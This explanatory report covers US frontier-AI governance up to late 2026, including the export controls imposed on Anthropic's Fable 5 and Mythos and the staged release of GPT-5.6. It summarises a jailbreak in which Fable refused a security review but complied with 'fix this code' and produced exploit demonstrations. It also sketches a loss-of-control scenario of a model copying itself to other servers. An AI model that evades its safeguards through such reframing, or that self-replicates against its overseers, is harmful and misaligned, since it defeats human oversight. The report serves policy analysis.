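# From restricting single AI models to a general framework for frontier AI risk

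## Frontier models and how they were governed before 2026

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. The newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples, but they will leave the category as their successors overtake them. A government that fears what such a model can do can restrict it by name, but that restriction won't cover the next similar model. Alternatively, it can adopt a general framework of standing rules that set out in advance which models they cover, how officials will assess them and what follows from the result. In 2026 the United States took the first approach and then began work on the second. Since 2023 it had already tried a reporting duty, an export rule and a programme of voluntary testing, while the companies wrote their own policies.

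A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defines a weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine the model's output for a given input (Federal Register, 2023). Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

Many frontier developers keep their models' weights private and offer hosted access. The model runs on servers the developer controls, and users send it requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can monitor for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Users can then run it on their own machines, retrain it to remove its refusals, and keep their copies whatever the developer later decides.

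Export law has made much the same distinction. OpenAI and Anthropic typically host their models in the United States, so users abroad get access to a model's capabilities but not its weights, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out. The Commerce Department has historically held that no export takes place when a foreigner uses software on an American server without being able to download it, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that view, a rule about exporting weights does not cover most of what people abroad do with these models.

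### Dangers, tests and safeguards

Most rules for frontier models address three dangers, all listed in the 2023 order: help with cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had found, and in some cases exploited, previously unknown flaws in major software, including some that had gone unnoticed for decades. *After Mythos*, an essay from the US advocacy group ARI, recounts the episode. A model could help with weapons by, for instance, coaching someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known pathogen. OpenAI judged that its deep research tool, before the company added protections, was close to giving novices meaningful help of this kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research group that tests frontier models, cites that finding. In a loss of control,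 for example, a model might copy itself onto other servers and earn money to keep running there, against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

Developers and governments look for these dangers with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things, when someone tries hard to make it do them. Specialists call this effort elicitation. It matters because a model that fails when a tester asks once may succeed for a user who asks more cleverly or gives it better tools. Anthropic ran trials to measure how much its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with biological tasks. It also measured how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored its answers on a public set of biology questions.

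A safeguard is a measure that reduces the chance that anyone uses a model's dangerous capabilities, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring conversations or limiting who has access. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, for example by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. What a model can do is therefore separate from how well its safeguards hold, and a refusal is evidence only about the safeguards. For this reason, developers often give government testers a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains. The 2023 order's definition likewise covered a model with dangerous capabilities even if the developer had fitted safeguards to it.

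### The institutions

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The centre also runs a taskforce through which other agencies lend it experts on nuclear, biological and cyber risks. By November 2026 it had changed names again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

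The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, belongs to the same taskforce. Since Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, it has led work on a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, has stronger powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, can require a licence to export them, and investigates civil and criminal violations. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, summarises these powers. They were written with goods such as chips and machine tools in mind, but they also cover software and technology, and therefore model weights.

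The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Like CAISI, it tests models with the developers' cooperation and cannot forbid a release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator that supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

### Developers' safety frameworks

The oldest general approach was the companies' own safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, including all the leading American developers, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

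The typical framework starts from threat models, which are plausible paths from a model's capabilities to a catastrophe. The developer derives a capability threshold from each path, the level of ability at which the path would become possible. It then evaluates its models at set times, usually during training, before release and afterwards, to see whether any is near a threshold. One that is needs stronger protection against theft of its weights and stronger safeguards on public use. If the developer cannot prepare these in time, it is supposed to withhold the model or even stop developing it.

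OpenAI's framework, for example, ties the safeguards it requires to a model's capabilities. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and it must then have adequate safeguards before release. One way a model can reach the "Critical" threshold is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

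The frameworks use similar terms but differ in what they cover. METR found that all twelve included deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Seven, the fewest for any element, committed to drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing. Magic and xAI set thresholds without making this commitment, which is a weakness because a threshold offers little protection if testing can miss that a model has crossed it.

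Coverage of the three dangers was uneven too. Of the twelve policies, all but Cohere's covered biological or chemical weapons. Meta's and G42's covered only those weapons and cyberattacks. Naver's and xAI's named loss of control, and a few others covered it under headings such as misalignment or autonomous replication. Half the policies also covered AI that speeds up its own development by automating AI research, a danger the 2023 order had not listed. Companies that addressed the same danger measured it differently. OpenAI compared a model's help with what a novice could do using the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind used a world without generative AI as its baseline. Two developers could therefore test the same model in good faith and disagree about whether it had crossed a risk threshold.

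The larger problem is that the developer writes the framework, runs the tests, interprets the results and can revise the framework. In a disputed example from ARI, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reached the company's own "High" rating for cybersecurity, and OpenAI allegedly released it without some of the safeguards that the rating required under certain readings of the framework. No outside body was responsible for deciding which reading was right. The frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, however. California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it, and the EU's code of practice asks its signatories for something similar.

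### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, was the US government's first attempt to impose a duty on frontier developers in general. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It targeted "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

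Because nobody can tell from that definition whether it covers a given model, the order added a compute threshold, which covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about twelve days to reach the main threshold. These figures were to apply only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions.

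Companies over the threshold had to tell the government about current and planned training runs, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, and on whether the model could replicate itself. The results were due before the model's public release, according to Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). But the order required only reporting. Models did not have to meet a set standard, and companies did not need permission to release them.

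President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Another order that month told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025). The Biden administration had proposed a rule to formalise the order's reporting requirement but never finalised it, according to ARI, so there was less to undo. The Trump White House called the requirement burdensome and bad for innovation. In June 2026, a new order invited developers to submit models for government review, which CIO Dive described as "a striking about-face". The reversal was partial, because the new review is voluntary, whereas the old reports were mandatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also sees a shift in focus from AI safety to security against threats such as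 cyberattacks, though it notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those of the old one.

### The export rule on model weights

In its last week, the Biden administration introduced a second measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It dealt mainly with the sale of advanced chips abroad, but it also placed model weights under export control. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model to many countries if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) lists broad exceptions. Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could move weights without a licence to anywhere but arms-embargoed countries. Open-weight models were exempt, as was any closed model less powerful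 than the best open-weight one, regardless of training compute, presumably because controlling it would deny adversaries nothing they couldn't already get.

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told enforcement staff to ignore it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticized the rule for burdening American companies and damaging relations with dozens of countries it had placed in a second tier. Neither criticism was specific to the control on model weights, which was dropped along with the rest of the rule.

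The rule was still law, however. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but an agency has to issue a new regulation to remove a published one. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the announcement amounted to a policy of non-enforcement and that the rule was still in effect. BIS did not formally rescind it until 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new regulation on chips and data centres, which added that nobody had ever enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the control-list entry for model weights was removed at the same time. For most of 2026, including the months in which it restricted models by name, the US government had a general control on frontier weights in its regulations and chose not to use it.

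### Testing by consent

Testing agreements between the government and AI companies were the approach that lasted best, and they required the least of the companies. In August 2024 the body that became CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which it would receive their major new models before and after public release. After the change of administration, CAISI kept the agreements but renegotiated their terms to suit the new government's priorities. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The agreements also allow for testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use material that they could not show to a company's ordinary staff.

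Government testers thus gained experience that no reporting duty would have given them. But NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to act on a finding. The Congressional Research Service identifies two further gaps in the original agreements, which did not provide for publishing the tests or include every frontier company.

The arrangement also depends on the standing of CAISI, the small office that runs it. In May 2026 CAISI had a newly appointed director, Chris Fall. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

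## Restricting a named model: Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

When testing is voluntary, the developer decides whether to release a model. Between April and July 2026, the Trump administration intervened in that decision for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, one model at a time. Each intervention was a single-model restriction, a government act that limits the release or use of one or more named models without setting a rule for similar models. Such a restriction can be a legal order backed by penalties or a request that the developer thinks it unwise to refuse. The administration used both within one month.

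A developer that holds back its own model, unlike one restricted by others, can reverse the decision without anyone else's permission. Anthropic held back Mythos in April because it judged the model too dangerous for general release.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic during the same months concerned the company rather than any one model. The Defense Department wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that when the talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label no American business had received before. The designation barred the armed forces, and contractors in their work for the Pentagon, from using any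 Anthropic model, however weak. The public could still use any model Anthropic offered. Anthropic is challenging the designation in court.

A ban on using an app on government devices, such as the one Congress passed against TikTok in 2022, names a product but doesn't restrict its use on other devices.

### Mythos Preview and the April objection

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that giving everyone a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws would endanger critical infrastructure. The partners in its access programme, Project Glasswing, used Mythos to repair their own software first. About 40 more American software companies joined the twelve launch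 partners after Anthropic consulted US security agencies.

Later in April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. The administration objected in private conversations but issued no legal order. The closest to a first-hand source is an official who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg on 29 April and confirmed that members of the administration had told Anthropic they disagreed with the plan (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*).

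The officials worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many newcomers without hindering the government's own use of Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The security worry had some basis, because a few unauthorised users from a private online forum had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The worry about computing power concerned the government's access to the model rather than any danger from it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint".

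Access still widened some weeks later, when Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on The Washington Post, write that the longer list damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with such controls a couple of weeks before it imposed them. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had cut off the telecommunications firm without any such threat. SK Telecom, which some press accounts named as the firm, said there was no basis for linking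 it with China. These accounts differ on the details, but officials were considering export controls before anyone reported a jailbreak of Fable.

### Fable 5 and the Amazon report

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work, and Fable 5 went to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable's main protection as a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on the day of the launch that an older model, Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests instead.

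Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. The administration complains that the company did not take the review process seriously. Multiple sources told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic that Fable would be the first test case for Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed a week earlier to set up a voluntary review of such models. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that account and the company's denials.

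Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also supplies it with computing power. Anthropic showed the researchers' unpublished report to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in handling software vulnerabilities, who describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

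Moussouris regards all this as ordinary defensive work. But a script that checks a repair may have to attempt the attack that the repair should stop. Anthropic later reported that in one instance Fable produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, which helps the government's case.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on a White House call about another subject. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

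On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic did not comply. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21 pm, and both models were offline by about 10 pm.

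*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) carries a report by Bloomberg, which obtained a copy of the letter. Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that until further notice the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

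### Why a nationality rule shut out everyone

In principle, Americans could have kept using Fable. Export law defines a "foreign person" as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. Because the definition depends on legal status rather than location, Anthropic could not have complied just by blocking internet addresses outside the United States. A French student in Boston would still have had access, and serving that student without a licence would have broken the order.

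The order took effect immediately. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It could be sure of excluding all foreign nationals only by blocking every user.

The rule also applied to Anthropic's staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that a control of this kind could bar some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. The rule did not change the formal position of users in China, whom Anthropic already prohibited from using its products. It newly affected allies, foreign residents of the United States and, because of the shutdown, Americans.

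### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's fullest account in a post on X the next day. Sacks said the government had received a warning that users could jailbreak Fable and passed it on to Anthropic, and that Amodei replied that the jailbreak was not serious and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). The administration then imposed the controls reluctantly, according to Sacks. He said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted by Rozenshtein).

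Officials also told Axios that they had restricted only Anthropic because, in their view, no other model passed the bar that Mythos had set. They said any model that reached it would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first harden its own defences. A further reason comes from a single unnamed person, who told Albergotti that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. After the dispute over the Korean firm, the suspicion may well have influenced officials, but the public evidence for it is thin.

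Anthropic responded on the night of the shutdown with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one kind of behaviour, and not of a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of hacking. It said the flaws Fable had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic also argued that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so requiring every developer to recall models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases. It said the government should have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Sources close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything.

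Later tests supported Anthropic's account of what the Amazon report had shown. Eight other models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could check the results.

The results do not fully resolve the officials' worry about what else a user might get from Fable, since the same underlying model had the full abilities of Mythos. If a plain request to fix some code got past the classifiers, a cleverer request might get further. According to Fox Business, administration officials believed that Amazon and five other companies had already unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Moussouris and Anthropic both contradict that description of the Amazon report. But both opposed the order, and neither describes what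 the other five companies told the government.

How carefully the government had checked is also in dispute. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, the government's testing centre. Less than a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the demand to withdraw the models, which left little time for a new evaluation. However, government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. By Anthropic's account, CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", which would make its findings hard to cite in support of the order.

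Some people suspected another motive. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and asked whether the decision was based on objective security concerns. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that denial harder to believe by celebrating the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

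### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, in which Commerce tells one company that it needs an export licence for a stated item. The letter is private and takes effect immediately, whereas an ordinary change to the export regulations is usually published and may go through a comment period. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and has often followed them with public rules. Kessler told the House committee that a letter does not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application involves.

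Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Under section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, BIS may require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, or serve their purposes. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

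Commerce also needed the "deemed export" rule to restrict foreigners inside the United States. Under section 734.13(b) of the regulations, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer in California who shows a controlled chip design to a colleague from India on a work visa has legally exported the design to India.

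These rules suit a design that one person hands to another, but Fable was a service that anyone could use at any time. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) asks whether the export would be the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability itself.

### Does using a hosted model export anything?

The main legal objection concerns the word "release". A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Fable's users received either, since they got only the model's answers. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology.

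In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS did not yet have that power. The bill is weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to clarify an agency's existing powers rather than to add new ones.

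The letter was also broader than Section 744.22, which deals with military intelligence in a defined set of countries. The letter covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls it unprecedented to use that concern to justify a worldwide requirement. The regulations also exempt software already in wide circulation, which gave Anthropic another possible defence.

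Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the authority was plausible and considered three things that Commerce might be controlling. The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would apply to some of Anthropic's employees and none of its ordinary customers.

A second possibility is that the model's answers are the controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable gave a foreign user a working attack, that answer might count as technology, and the company would clearly have released it. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick required a licence for the models and did not mention particular answers or say which controlled items they would help anyone build.

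The broadest reading covers all access to the running model. Rozenshtein says the government would have to defend this as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The government might also cite distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The government could then argue that enough access amounts to a transfer of the technology. Rozenshtein counters that programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the object code that a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. If that laborious process does not make sharing object code a controlled release, distillation should not make access to a chatbot one.

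The essay also rejects the idea that Commerce could have used its published control list, because the Trump administration had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. However, the rule's unenforced entry for model weights was still law. It would not have helped much, since the government wanted to stop people from using a service.

The objectors have the stronger argument on hosted access, because Commerce's published opinions support them and Lutnick did not explain in his letter why those opinions no longer applied. The two provisions are worded more broadly, though, and a court might well hesitate to second-guess a finding about national security. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

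### Twelve questions from Congress

On 18 June four members of Congress, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick about the precedent. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), they asked twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June.

The legal questions were what facts supported a finding of military-intelligence risk, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler gave a partial answer in July, saying that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

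The members also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had evaluated all of them against one standard. They asked who in the administration could restore access and by what criteria, and whether other developers should expect similar letters. Anthropic would have needed those answers to know what to fix, and its competitors to know whether their own models might be restricted.

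### Clearance for some, and a request to OpenAI

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington and worked with them through the rest of June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. The list named more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick did not mention Fable. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government cleared the version with fewer safeguards first because it knew who would be using it.

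On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but did not open it to the public. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explained that OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to reporting by The Information cited in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. About 20 partners received access, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*.

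OpenAI cooperated with this but objected to it. It wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It said that cooperating was the surest route to a wider release within weeks.

The request roughly matched the bar officials had described two weeks earlier. On ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, the largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview while generating about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete one on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. Nobody reported a jailbreak as the reason for the delay, and the administration seems to have acted on the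 model's abilities alone.

Unlike the Fable order, the request imposed no licence requirement, so OpenAI had no order to contest in court. Its limited release was still a restriction in practice, because the government had asked for it and approved each partner.

### The controls end

On 30 June, eighteen days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. In the withdrawal letter, he listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that he also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for reimposing it and offered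 no hearing or appeal.

Anthropic promised that before it broadly releases a model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, along with staff to help test them. It also promised to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, dedicate teams and computing power to joint research, and work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

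It had also trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but made Fable refuse more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this when she argued that nobody could remove the blocked behaviour without making the model worse at defence.

GPT-5.6 followed a week later. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release all three GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official objected to the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. But a week earlier, Lutnick had written in a post of working with Anthropic to "analyze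 and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Kessler was more explicit in his July testimony, saying that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

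## The argument for general rules over single-model orders

By July 2026 the US administration had restricted models from two companies without telling a third what would get its own model restricted. Many people in industry and policy research took this as proof that the country needed general rules. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A dangerous capability that appears in one frontier model soon appears in others.
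2. An order that names one model leaves its equals untouched.
3. When officials do not announce their criteria, companies cannot predict whether they will be able to release a model, and officials have room for favouritism.
4. Lawmakers or officials can write usable criteria in advance.
5. The state can apply those criteria competently.

Someone could accept every criticism here of single-model orders and still reject general rules, arguing that nobody can write good ones or that the government would apply them badly.

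### How long Mythos's lead lasted

There was reason to expect Mythos's abilities to spread. As ARI notes, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that they did not come from specialised training. Mythos was better than its predecessors at many things, including hacking. Rivals trying to build generally better models would then develop similar abilities.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure how well a model exploits flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to thirteen months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

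Being seven months ahead of trend means that, at the earlier pace of progress, a model this good would have arrived around November 2026. A rival that also beat the trend would catch up in less than seven months, and GPT-5.5 was already ahead of the trend.

It is unclear how much better Mythos is than earlier models at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI followed, the number of serious recorded vulnerabilities rose 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Earlier models may therefore already have had some of the capabilities that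 alarmed people about Mythos.

GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, and The Decoder reported that it matched Mythos in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Those tests used an early checkpoint of Mythos, saved before development had finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in six of ten attempts, against three of ten for GPT-5.5. The later checkpoint also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. But by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had announced Sol on 26 June, so Anthropic's lead on this test lasted less than three months.

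Another test showed Mythos well ahead for longer. The consultancy Booz Allen scored 18 American and Chinese models on finding flaws and carrying out intrusions. Mythos scored 80, Grok-4.5 scored 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46, and only Mythos completed a whole attack without human help. CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026), a Chinese trade report from September, adds that Booz Allen expected most of the others to catch up within six months.

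OpenAI did so faster than that. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it on every completed run, and the institute had tested the newer one by mid-November. Mythos 5 has not completed this network, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that even an open-weight Chinese model now matches Mythos 5 on three others.

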